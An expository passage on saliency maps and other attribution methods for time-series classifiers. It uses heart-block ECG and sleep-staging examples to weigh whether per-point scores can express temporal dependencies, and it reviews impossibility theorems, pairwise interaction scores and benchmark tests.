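# Saliency maps and memory-based explanation for time-series classifiers

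## Time-series classifiers, temporal relations and saliency maps

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered by time, such as the voltage across a patient's chest or the electrical activity of the brain over a night. A time-series classifier is a program that assigns such a sequence to one of a fixed list of classes, such as heart rhythms or sleep stages. Many accurate classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can read the reason for a decision from their parameters, so researchers have developed methods for explaining the decisions. Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024), in *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification*, observe that most of these methods produce a saliency map, which gives each moment of the signal a score for how much it mattered to the decision. Software usually draws the scores as colours over the signal, so that a doctor can see which stretches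 scored highest. Many diagnoses, though, depend on how successive stretches compare, and researchers disagree about whether a score for each moment can explain such diagnoses.

### What the classifier takes in and gives out

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, write a time-series classifier as a function

$$F:\mathbb{R}^{T\times D}\to[0,1]^{C}$$

The input $x$ is a table of numbers with $T$ time steps and $D$ channels, where each channel is one of the signals that the equipment records simultaneously. The output is a list of $C$ probabilities, one per class, which add up to 1. The predicted class, $\hat y$, is the one with the highest probability. Training adjusts the parameters of the function $F$ on recordings that experts have labelled, until $F$ gives high probability to the right labels.

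In sleep staging, for example, clinicians divide a night's recording into 30-second epochs and assign each to one of five stages: wakefulness, three depths of non-REM sleep (N1, N2 and N3) and REM sleep. Tripathi (2008), in *Technical notes for digital polysomnography recording in sleep medicine practice*, recommends that the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records brain activity from the scalp, have at least three channels, each sampled at least 200 times a second. At these minimums, one epoch is a table of 6,000 by 3, or 18,000 numbers, which the classifier turns into five probabilities.

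Heartbeats and epochs are segments, stretches of the table that people treat as one unit, and are not part of this definition. The length of the input still matters a good deal, because a classifier that receives a single epoch cannot take earlier epochs into account, however well it is trained.

### Diagnoses that lie between segments

A normal heartbeat starts with an electrical impulse in the heart's upper chambers (the atria) that travels to the lower chambers (the ventricles). On an electrocardiogram (ECG), the atria produce a small bump, the P wave, and the ventricles produce a tall spike, the QRS complex. The PR interval is the time from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, and is normally no more than 200 milliseconds. In second-degree heart block, some impulses never reach the ventricles, causing dropped beats, which appear on the ECG as P waves with no QRS complex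 after them.

Three American heart societies distinguish two types of heart block by the PR intervals before a dropped beat in their guideline on slow heart rhythms, *2018 ACC/AHA/HRS guideline on the evaluation and management of patients with bradycardia* (Kusumoto, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2019). In Mobitz type I, also known as Wenckebach block, the PR interval gradually lengthens until conduction fails, as in 180, 220 and 260 ms. In Mobitz type II the interval does not gradually lengthen, so intervals of 180, 180 and 180 ms before the same dropped beat point to type II.

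Treatment depends on the type. Type I is typically benign, in that it does not progress suddenly to complete heart block. For patients without symptoms, the guideline by Kusumoto and colleagues advises against a pacemaker when the block is in the atrioventricular node, the relay between atria and ventricles. Type II has a worse outlook because it arises further down, where complete block can begin without warning. The guideline recommends a permanent pacemaker for type II whether or not the patient has symptoms, unless the cause is reversible or physiologic.

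The dropped beat looks the same in both traces, and no single earlier beat distinguishes them. A PR interval of 220 ms is longer than normal, but three 220 ms intervals before the drop would fit type II just as well as a run of 180 ms intervals. The diagnostic meaning of a 220 ms interval therefore depends on the neighbouring beats. This is a temporal dependency, in which the meaning of one segment for the class depends on other segments, on their order or on their spacing.

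Three beats before the gap are not quite enough to identify type II. Barold and Herweg (2024), in *Mobitz type II second-degree atrioventricular block*, call type II the most commonly misdiagnosed arrhythmia and mostly blame competing definitions. Many textbooks require only that the PR interval not lengthen before the dropped beat. Barold and Herweg also require an unchanged PR interval after it and a constant sinus rate, which is the pace of the P waves. The cardiologist must also rule out concealed extra beats, which can imitate either type. The interval after the drop matters because the intervals late in a long type I sequence can be too similar to tell apart, and then only the shorter interval after the drop identifies the block as type I. The sinus rate matters because a surge in vagus nerve activity can slow it and block a beat at the same moment. This event is generally benign, but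 it resembles type II even when all the PR intervals match.

The condition on both sides of the gap also appears in the American College of Cardiology's *Guidelines Made Simple 2018 Bradycardia* (2018), a booklet of tables from the guideline. A Brazilian guideline, the *Diretriz da Sociedade Brasileira de Cardiologia sobre a Análise e Emissão* (2022), adds that in typical type I block the interval after the drop is the shortest of all and that the increments shrink from beat to beat, so a real trace would more likely run 180, 220, 240 than 180, 220, 260. With these conditions in place, the same three intervals can lead to quite different readings:

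| PR intervals before the dropped beat | PR interval after it | Pace of the P waves | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180, 220, 260 ms | 180 ms | steady | Mobitz I |
| 180, 180, 180 ms | 180 ms | steady | Mobitz II |
| 180, 180, 180 ms | 150 ms | steady | Mobitz I, atypical form |
| 180, 180, 180 ms | 180 ms | slowing | vagal block, not Mobitz II |
| 180 ms (every second beat drops) | 180 ms | steady | type undetermined |

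Kusumoto and colleagues single out the case in the last row. When only every second P wave gets through, the trace never has two conducted beats in a row to compare, so doctors cannot tell the type from the ECG alone. They may then use an exercise test or a recording from inside the heart.

Sleep scoring has a rule with the same structure, but it can depend on events further back in time. Two EEG patterns mark stage N2. The K complex is a sharp negative wave followed by a positive one, together lasting at least half a second, and the sleep spindle is a burst of 11 to 16 waves a second. Many epochs contain neither, only low-amplitude activity of mixed frequency. Under the 2007 manual of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, as described by Tripathi, such an epoch counts as N2 if spindles, or K complexes without an arousal, came before it. After an arousal, a brief shift towards waking, the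 same activity counts as N1 until a new spindle or K complex appears. Two epochs with identical contents can therefore have different stages, and the spindle that accounts for the difference may be several epochs earlier.

Shortening the epochs does not remove the dependence on context. In *Optimizing automated sleep stage scoring of 5-s mini-epochs*, a group of sleep clinicians and researchers adapted the scoring rules to five-second epochs and still relied on the surrounding context when an epoch lacked clear features. In *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave sleep technicians both 15-minute recordings and isolated epochs. The isolated epochs made the task harder because the technicians could not use what came before.

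### Saliency maps, post-hoc and intrinsic explanation, and faithfulness

A saliency map for an input $x$ is a table $A(F,x)$ of the same shape as $x$. Each entry, called an attribution, represents the contribution of the value $x_{t,d}$, at time $t$ in channel $d$, to the probability of the predicted class. Some methods give signed attributions, which are positive for values that raised the probability and negative for values that lowered it. Others report only the size of the effect. A coarser map has one number for each segment, such as a heartbeat.

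Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification*, divide explanations by where they come from. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that is applied after training and leaves the classifier unchanged. An intrinsic or built-in explanation, which they also call "ante-hoc", consists of quantities that the classifier itself computes in reaching its decision. A small decision tree is the simplest case, since a reader can follow its branches from the input to the class.

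Most saliency maps are post-hoc, but some are intrinsic. Nguyen and colleagues produced both kinds for MrSEQL, a classifier that converts a signal into strings of symbols, picks out the substrings that best separate the classes and gives each a weight. The intrinsic map scores each time point by adding up the weights of the substrings that cover it. The researchers also applied a post-hoc method to the same classifier to get a second map of the same decision. Maps from different methods often disagree, and it is unclear what would make one of them right.

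Explanations are usually judged by their faithfulness, the degree to which they reflect what the model's output depended on. An explanation can be faithful even if the model's reasons are medically unsound. According to Barold and Herweg, about 70–80% of type II heart block cases come with bundle branch block, a conduction fault that widens the QRS complex. A network could therefore in principle pick out most type II cases by the width of the QRS complex, without comparing PR intervals. A cardiologist would find a faithful map of that network odd, because it would highlight the QRS complexes, and would think an inaccurate map that highlighted the PR intervals looked right.

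Since nobody knows beforehand what a network relies on, researchers test faithfulness indirectly. Jang and colleagues start from a removal test. One removes the $K$ points with the highest attributions, which gives a new input $x_K^{\uparrow}$, and measures how far the probability of the predicted class moves:

$$\Delta\hat y=\left|F_{\hat y}(x)-F_{\hat y}(x_K^{\uparrow})\right|$$

If the output depended on those points, the change should be large. Jang and colleagues prefer measuring this change to measuring the drop in accuracy, because accuracy depends on the true labels and therefore on the data as well as the classifier. When a network has learned a spurious correlation, removing the points it relies on can even improve its accuracy. Artificial data with a known answer only partly solve the problem, because a network may reach the right class without using the feature that the experimenter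 planted.

### Gradient-based attribution

Post-hoc attribution methods fall into two main families. Gradient-based methods work from the derivatives of the network's output. The plain gradient is

$$G_{t,d}(x)=\frac{\partial F_{\hat y}(x)}{\partial x_{t,d}}$$

This is the rate at which the probability of the predicted class changes when the value at time $t$ in channel $d$ changes by a tiny amount. The method takes little compute because a single backward pass through the network yields the derivatives for all time points and channels. The sleep-staging tool of Hwang and colleagues uses it to highlight stretches of EEG where this rate is high. The plain gradient is limited because it describes only the immediate surroundings of $x$. Once a network is almost certain of a class, small changes to the signal hardly change the probability, so the gradient can be close to zero even at points that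 the decision depends on.

Integrated Gradients gets round this by collecting gradients along a whole path. The path starts from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of the signal, and ends at the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(x)=(x_{t,d}-x'_{t,d})\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial F_{\hat y}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,d\alpha$$

For time series, the baseline is typically all zeros, so the calculation starts from a flat line ($\alpha=0$) and scales the recording up in small steps to its full height ($\alpha=1$). It takes the gradient at every step, averages the gradients, and multiplies each point's average by the signal's value at that point. The attributions of all points add up to $F_{\hat y}(x)-F_{\hat y}(x')$, the entire change in output between baseline and signal.

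Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score with respect to each of a convolutional network's internal feature maps. It then weights each map by its average gradient and sums the weighted maps into a coarse heat map.

### Perturbation-based attribution

Perturbation-based methods require only the ability to run the classifier on altered inputs. Occlusion is the most direct. One replaces a point or a segment $S$ with baseline values and records how much the probability falls:

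$$O_S(x)=F_{\hat y}(x)-F_{\hat y}(x_{S\leftarrow x'})$$

Here $x_{S\leftarrow x'}$ is the signal with $S$ replaced and everything else intact. A segment's score depends on the rest of the signal. If two segments carry the same information, removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so occlusion gives both a score of zero.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, removes segments in every possible combination. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ segments, and let $v(S)$ be the classifier's output when the segments in $S$ stay and baseline values replace the rest. The attribution of segment $i$ is

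$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in the output when segment $i$ joins the segments in $S$. The fraction in front turns the sum into an average over all the orders of adding the segments one at a time. Like the attributions of Integrated Gradients, Shapley values add up to the difference between the output for the full signal and the output for the baseline. Computing them exactly becomes infeasible as the number of segments grows. A strip of ten heartbeats has 1,024 combinations, which a computer can handle, but for 6,000 separate time points the number of combinations has more than 1,800 digits. Practical versions, of which SHAP is the best known, therefore estimate the values or group points into segments.

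A toy classifier shows how the formulas differ. Let a signal have two segments with strengths $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1, and let the output be $0.2a+0.6ab$. Segment A alone then gives 0.2, segment B alone gives nothing, and the two together give 0.8. With zero as the baseline the attributions are:

| Method | Segment A | Segment B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
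| Occlusion | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The disagreement comes entirely from the interaction term $0.6ab$, the part of the two segments' joint effect that remains after subtracting their separate effects. Occlusion attributes the full 0.6 to each segment, because removing either one makes the term zero, while the Shapley value attributes 0.3 to each.

LIME is also a perturbation-based method. It runs the classifier on many altered copies of one input, fits a simple model to the outputs, and uses that model's weights as the attributions.

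### Three positions

Researchers disagree about how much saliency scores can explain when a diagnosis depends on how segments relate to each other. Critics of saliency maps argue that the maps fail in these cases because a score for each moment doesn't show how one segment compares with another. Jang and colleagues, and others who adapt attribution methods to time series, think the maps can be repaired by changing how the methods alter the signal, so that the attributions reflect temporal dependencies. Advocates of built-in explanation want the explanation to come from the classifier's own workings. They favor above all an external memory, a table of slots that the network writes to and reads from, with a record of which earlier segments it used. Theissler and colleagues report these advocates' wider case against black-box models in critical decisions.

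## The argument that a saliency map cannot express a relation

Critics argue that a saliency map cannot express a relation because it scores each part of the input separately. A strip of 30 heartbeats, scored beat by beat, gets 30 numbers, none of which represents a dependency between two or more beats. If beats 4 and 7 both score highly, the map doesn't show whether the classifier compared them or used each independently.

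Mekonnen (2025), in *Explaining Time Series Classifiers Through Post-Hoc XAI Methods Capturing Temporal Dependencies*, makes this criticism of LIME and SHAP, which tend to ignore temporal dependencies because they treat every time step or segment as an independent feature. Mekonnen considers scoring segments instead of points only a partial remedy, since segment scores can still miss relationships between segments and also vary with the segment width. Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *EXCODER* that scores for single points may leave out the wider temporal context, and that gradient-based methods can struggle with long-range dependencies. Both papers make these claims to motivate new methods and do not test the claims separately.

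SHAP scores do include joint effects, so "ignore" is a little strong. But SHAP divides each joint effect among the segments, so a reader can't tell from a segment's score which part was joint, or with which other segment.

### Three models with the same map

Two segments are enough to show the problem. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 where a segment is present and 0 where baseline values have replaced it, so that the real input is $(1,1)$ and the baseline is $(0,0)$. Consider three models:

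- The AND model, $x_1x_2$, needs both segments.
- The averaging model, $(x_1+x_2)/2$, adds one half for each segment, whatever the other one is.
- The OR model, $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$, needs only one segment, and either will do.

All three models give 1 for the full signal and 0 for the baseline. They differ only when one segment is missing, in which case the AND model gives 0, the averaging model gives 1/2 and the OR model gives 1.

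Integrated Gradients raises both strengths together from 0 to 1. When both equal $\alpha$, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $\alpha$ for the AND model, 1/2 for the averaging model and $1-\alpha$ for the OR model, and each averages 1/2 over the path. For the Shapley value, a segment contributes 0 when added first and 1 when added second in the AND model, and 1 when added first and 0 when added second in the OR model, so the average is again 1/2.

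| Score | AND model | Averaging model | OR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, each segment | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value, each segment | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Occlusion, each segment | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Second difference, for the pair | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The last row is a score for the pair:

$$\Delta_{12}=F(1,1)-F(1,0)-F(0,1)+F(0,0)$$

The interaction between segments 1 and 2 equals the effect of adding segment 1 when segment 2 is present, minus the effect of adding it when segment 2 is absent. A positive value means the segments complement each other, a negative value means they duplicate each other, and zero means they act independently.

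The table also shows why Integrated Gradients loses the information. Its path runs straight from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ and never passes through $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, the two inputs on which the models disagree. Jang and colleagues make a similar objection, that scaling a whole recording up from zero never breaks a temporal relation, so they mask parts of the signal.

Occlusion does separate the three models, but its map for the OR model is blank, even though the output depends entirely on the two segments. This can happen in sleep scoring when both a spindle and a K complex precede a quiet epoch, since either one is enough to make the epoch N2.

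Nor does occlusion identify an interaction in general. A weaker AND model, $x_1x_2/2$, scores 1/2 and 1/2, exactly like the averaging model. One could tell these two apart by their outputs for the full signal, but with four segments even that fails. Compare

$$F=\tfrac12(x_1x_2+x_3x_4)\qquad\text{and}\qquad G=\tfrac12(x_1x_3+x_2x_4)$$

The model $F$ pairs segment 1 with segment 2, while $G$ pairs segment 1 with segment 3. Both models output 1 for the full signal. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give every segment 1/4 in both models, and occlusion and the plain gradient give every segment 1/2 in both. Each method therefore produces the same map for $F$ as for $G$, so none of the maps shows which segments the model pairs.

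### Spacing in heart block

The evidence for type I heart block is a change in the spacing between waves, and each wave can look normal by itself. The extra 40 ms in a longer PR interval are a nearly flat line, which attribution methods with a zero baseline handle poorly. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the signal's value, so a point at exactly zero volts gets zero attribution, however much the network relies on the gap. Occlusion replaces the flat stretch with zeros, which barely changes the input. Both methods can colour the waves at either end of the interval but cannot represent its length.

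Treating whole PR intervals as the features avoids the flat stretch, but the three-model problem returns. Suppose the first and last intervals before a dropped beat can each be 180 or 260 ms. Let $x_1=1$ if the first is 180 ms and $x_2=1$ if the last is 260 ms. The interval lengthens only when both are 1, so a classifier that detects lengthening is the AND model. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value credit each interval with one half. They give the same credit for a classifier that adds half a point for a short first interval and half a point for a long last one, without comparing them.

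Type II is harder still, because its sign is that the intervals match. Code each of two intervals as 0 for 180 ms and 1 for 220 ms. A classifier that outputs 1 when they are equal is then

$$F=1-x_1-x_2+2x_1x_2$$

Suppose the real trace has two intervals of 220 ms and the baseline has two of 180 ms. The intervals match within each trace, so the output is 1 for both traces and the attributions must add up to zero. By symmetry, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give zero to each interval. Yet changing either interval alone to 180 ms would flip the decision, and the second difference is 2.

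Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, found the reverse of this case in a neural network representing XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gave identical attributions to the input with both features off, where there was nothing to explain, and the input with both on, where two effects had cancelled.

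### An attempted proof for forecasting models

The July 2026 preprint *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* tries to prove this argument formally, though for models that forecast the next values of a series, not for classifiers. In its main example, each value depends on the one before, $x_2=\delta x_1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. One model forecasts from the latest value alone, $\beta x_2$, and another uses both, $\beta x_2+\gamma x_1$. If $x_1$ is scored by how far knowing it shifts the expected forecast, it gets a positive score even in the model that never uses it, because $x_1$ predicts $x_2$. When $\gamma=-2\beta\delta$, $x_1$ gets the same score in both models.

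The preprint's own experiment weakens this result. KernelSHAP, the usual way of estimating SHAP values, correctly scored $x_1$ at 0.00 for the model that did not use it and 0.42 for the model that did. Integrated Gradients was also right on both. By the preprint's standard, these methods went wrong only in another case, where $x_2$ was an exact multiple of $x_1$ and the model contained a term, $\gamma(x_2-\delta x_1)$, that is zero on every real input. KernelSHAP then gave $x_1$ a score of 0.20. That failure comes from testing the model on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in its training data. It is also debatable whether this is a failure, since the model's formula does contain $x_1$.

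According to the abstract, the problem lies in how existing methods compute their scores, "not the scalar format itself". But a later passage calls the problem representational, because one number cannot record which other variables a dependency is conditioned on. The proposed replacement is a transition tensor, a table with one number for each combination of input variable, time and forecast variable. In a classifier, classes would take the place of forecast variables, so the tensor would amount to one ordinary saliency map per class, with no entries for pairs of segments.

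### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit of another kind. Their theorems cover every attribution method with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = F(x)-\mathbb{E}\,F(X')$$

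An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

The user in their setting wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves by up to $\delta$ from its present value and everything else stays fixed. Does the output rise, for example, or does it change at all? The theorems need two assumptions:

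1. The baseline lies at least partly outside this range of $\pm\delta$. A baseline of all zeros usually does.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough. For any behaviour inside the range, it must contain models that behave in that way there and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size that use ReLU, the function $\max(0,x)$, satisfy this when the behaviour inside the range is itself piecewise linear.

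Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any number, some model in the class has that behaviour near $x$ and that number as its attribution. The case of a single feature shows why, because completeness then fixes the attribution at $F(x)-F(x')$, the difference in height between two points on a curve, which does not determine the slope at $x$.

It follows that no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee better answers than guessing. Let sensitivity be the probability of a right answer when the model has the behaviour in question, and specificity the probability of a right answer when it does not, each for the least favourable model. Then

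$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip already reaches this limit, with 1/2 for each.

Attribution methods might do better on trained networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used each method's attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

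None of the datasets was a time series, and the theorems do not apply to occlusion or the plain gradient, because neither is complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can be used to answer the sensitivity question perfectly for small enough changes. The theorems also do not change the literal meaning of an Integrated Gradients score, which is a share of the difference between signal and baseline.

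The theorems do not concern relations between features, which is the more important gap for the dispute about temporal dependencies. They would also hold for a classifier that judged every heartbeat separately. They are a reason to distrust Integrated Gradients and SHAP as guides to how a small change in the signal would affect the classifier's output, but they do not show that comparisons between segments are especially hard to explain.

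Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and querying the model directly. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, they calculate that about 20,000 runs reveal, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%. A much smaller experiment could address a cardiologist's question: one could rebuild the trace with equal PR intervals, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the probability of type I falls.

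A later result applies more directly to signals. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated (collinear). The proof relies on there being equally good models that rank the correlated features differently. Neighbouring points of an ECG are strongly correlated, as are successive heartbeats, so this limit probably applies to rankings of them. Like the earlier theorems, though, the result is about scores for single features.

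### Scores for pairs

Defenders of post-hoc explanation can accept the three-model example and answer that nothing forces them to stop at one score per segment. Janizek and colleagues extend Integrated Gradients to pairs by applying it twice. An Integrated Gradients attribution is itself a function of the input, so one can compute attributions for the attribution. The result, Integrated Hessians, scores two different features $i$ and $j$ as

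$$\Gamma_{ij}=(x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\int_0^1\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2F\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

The second derivative measures how the effect of one feature changes with the other. Each feature also gets a score for itself, $\Gamma_{ii}$, which is its ordinary attribution minus its scores with all other features. In the three models the scores are:

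| Integrated Hessians | AND model | Averaging model | OR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each segment with itself | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Each segment with the other | 1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |
| Row total | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The row totals are the Integrated Gradients attributions. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) prove in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* that this holds in general. An ordinary map therefore gives only the row totals of a table of pairs, and many different tables have the same totals. Butler and colleagues conclude that interactions cannot be detected from the attributions alone. They extend the method to triples and draw the scores as graphs, with features as nodes and interactions as edges. On artificial data from a known formula with eight inputs, the graphs recovered the products in the formula.

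The Shapley value has a counterpart too, the Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives it as

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}v(S)$$

$$\Delta_{ij}v(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

This index averages the second difference from the three-model example over the sets of other segments that may be present. With only two segments, there are no others to average over, and the index is +1 for the AND model, 0 for the averaging model and −1 for the OR model.

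However, these scores no longer add up to the output. In the AND model, the pair gets 1 and each segment keeps its Shapley value of 1/2, so the scores total 2 for an output of 1. According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), the Shapley-Taylor index of 2019 restored the sum. For the AND model, it gives 0 to each segment and 1 to the pair.

### Cost and reliability

The number of scores grows quickly. Thirty heartbeats make 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and the 18,000 numbers in a single three-channel sleep epoch make about 162 million pairs. Computing one second difference for each pair of heartbeats takes only 466 runs of the classifier: one on the full strip, 30 with one beat missing and 435 with two missing. The exact Shapley interaction index also needs every other combination, which takes more than a billion runs. Janizek and colleagues timed an approximate version on 1,000 inputs to a small network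 and estimated that it would take 1,000 hours with 500 features. Integrated Hessians was slower than its competitors with few features but scaled better, because graphics processors can compute the second derivatives in parallel.

Integrated Hessians gives zero for every interaction in a ReLU network, because the network is piecewise linear and its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU after training with a smooth approximation, $\tfrac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta x})$. Earlier work had shown that this changes the outputs very little, but the explanation is then computed on a slightly different network.

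Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, give a reason to be cautious about pair scores in practice. They trained networks on artificial data built from AND, OR and XOR rules, with irrelevant inputs added, and tested 14 attribution methods. One measure was how often a method scored an irrelevant input above one the rule needed. Averaged over networks with perfect accuracy, this happened in 26% of cases for Integrated Gradients, the best method, and in 45% for KernelSHAP. SHAP-IQ, which estimates Shapley interactions, did worse, at 52%.

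That comparison is somewhat unfair to SHAP-IQ, because it reduced each input's pair scores to their maximum. But Schwenke and Atzmueller also tried reproducing the networks' decisions from tables of pair scores. The SHAP-IQ tables matched 61% of the decisions, while tables made by copying KernelSHAP's single scores into every pair matched 67%. Schwenke and Atzmueller still favour higher-order scores, because all the methods did poorly on XOR and a simple explanation of an XOR with $n$ inputs needs scores for groups of $n$. They expect XOR to be rare in images and text. However, checking whether PR intervals match follows the same logic as XOR with the answer reversed, so heart block may be one of the exceptions.

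### Pair scores in work on time series

Time-series researchers have so far made little use of these methods. *KnowIt* (2025), a software toolkit for time-series models, defines a feature interaction as the effect of one feature's value on the attribution of another, but the attribution methods it offers all give single scores. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) comes closer by scoring a group of channels over a stretch of time as one unit, so an effect that involves several channels is no longer spread over many small scores. However, it does not score one stretch of time against another. *CoLaX* (November 2026) is presented as a context-aware explanation method, but it gives one Shapley score per segment and drops the sign.

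Schwenke and Atzmueller's tables of pairs come from their earlier research on time series, where they filled them with attention weights from transformer networks. Each table averages over a whole dataset, so it shows which pairs of values at which positions tend to go with a class, but not what determined the classification of a particular patient.

*From Graphs to Gradients* (2026), on computer-controlled physical systems, computes second derivatives only for the variables with the highest individual scores, because the full table is noisy and takes a lot of computation. With heart block, this shortcut could discard the pair that matters, since two matching intervals can both score zero. *H-Sets* (2026) uses second derivatives to find groups of interacting features in images, then gives each group one number and converts the result back into a saliency map.

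### How far the argument reaches

The three-model example also applies to built-in explanations. If they give one score per segment, they cannot express a relation between segments, even if the classifier really used every score. The *TimeSliver* (2026) classifier, for example, combines information from all segments and derives its explanation from that combination, but it gives the user only one positive and one negative score for each segment. The argument therefore favours explanations that record which segments the classifier used together, whether they are built in or post-hoc.

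A single score can express a relation if it scores a relation. *C-SHAP for time series* (2025) computes Shapley values for high-level concepts instead of points. Mekonnen scores events such as a rising trend, described by its start, duration and average gradient. If "the PR interval lengthens" were one of the concepts, a single score would be enough to explain type I block, provided that someone had thought of the concept beforehand and could remove it from the trace without changing anything else.

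An ordinary saliency map can still show correctly where the evidence is. Both segments matter in the AND model and in the averaging model, and every method in the first table marks both. If a map coloured the PR intervals on either side of a dropped beat, a cardiologist would know where to look and could measure the intervals in a few seconds. The measurements would show whether the intervals lengthen, but not whether the network had compared them.

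## What tests of saliency maps on time series have found

It is hard to check whether saliency maps at least mark the places that matter in real recordings, because these come without a list of the points the network used. Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2026), whose *ExplainTS* collects trained models and explanations for 103 classification tasks, note that researchers therefore have to use indirect measures of faithfulness. The alternative is to plant a pattern in artificial signals and see whether the maps mark it.

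### Planted patterns

In an early large test of this kind, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built 70 artificial datasets in which each signal was a table of 50 channels by 50 time steps. They filled each table with noise from one of seven random processes and chose a region to indicate the class. In most datasets they added 1 to every value in that region for the positive class and subtracted 1 for the negative class. The region could be a box in the middle, a box that moved from signal to signal, a few time steps or a few channels. It covered more than 35% of the table in the easiest versions and less than 5% in the hardest.

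They trained four kinds of network on these data:

- an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the signal step by step and updates an internal state;
- an LSTM with input-cell attention, which can look at several time steps at once;
- a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides learned filters along the signal;
- a transformer, which compares all time steps with each other.

They then applied ten saliency methods to each network, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and sampled Shapley values, with a random ranking as a control. The reported results cover only networks with an accuracy above 95%, since a saliency map can't be expected to show a pattern the network hasn't learned.

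Ismail and colleagues scored each map by masking the values that together held a given percentage of the total saliency and measuring how far accuracy fell. They replaced the masked values with new noise from the process that generated the signal, so the masked signals stayed close to the training data. They also calculated precision, the share of marked values that were informative, and recall, the share of informative values that the map marked.

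Many combinations of network and method marked the right time steps but not the right channels within them. At an informative time step, a typical map marked almost every channel, including those that held only noise, so recall across channels was high and precision was low. For the plain LSTM, masking by saliency did not clearly differ from masking at random. A moving box was harder to locate than a fixed one. On the TCN, the plain gradient's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.331 for the fixed box and 0.225 for the moving one.

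The failure seems to require several channels. When Ismail and colleagues gave the same tables to an image network, or rearranged them into one long channel for the TCN, the maps highlighted the informative values well. They don't identify the mathematical cause, but they propose a correction, Temporal Saliency Rescaling, that scores time steps and channels separately. The results are fairly encouraging for a single-lead ECG, because the maps mostly highlighted the right moments, but an EEG with several channels is closer to the case where the maps failed.

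### Early evidence in recurrent networks

In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), Ismail and several of the same colleagues found that saliency in recurrent networks fades with distance from the end of the signal, so the maps highlight the last time steps even when the evidence comes earlier.

The chain rule suggests why. Let $h_t$ be the internal state after step $t$ of $T$. The input $x_t$ affects the output only through all the later states, so its gradient is a long product:

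$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_T}\left(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_{k-1}}\right)\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

If each factor in the product multiplies the gradient by 0.9, an input 50 steps before the last gets about 1/200 of the last input's gradient. This is a serious bias for sleep staging, because a spindle several epochs back can determine the stage of a quiet epoch, but its saliency would fade before that of later inputs.

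Low saliency scores for the early part of a signal may be correct, because a recurrent network may not have retained that part. This can be tested with signals that contain evidence for the class only at the beginning. If the network still classifies them correctly, it must have used that evidence, and a map that marks only the end is wrong.

### Classes that depend on frequency

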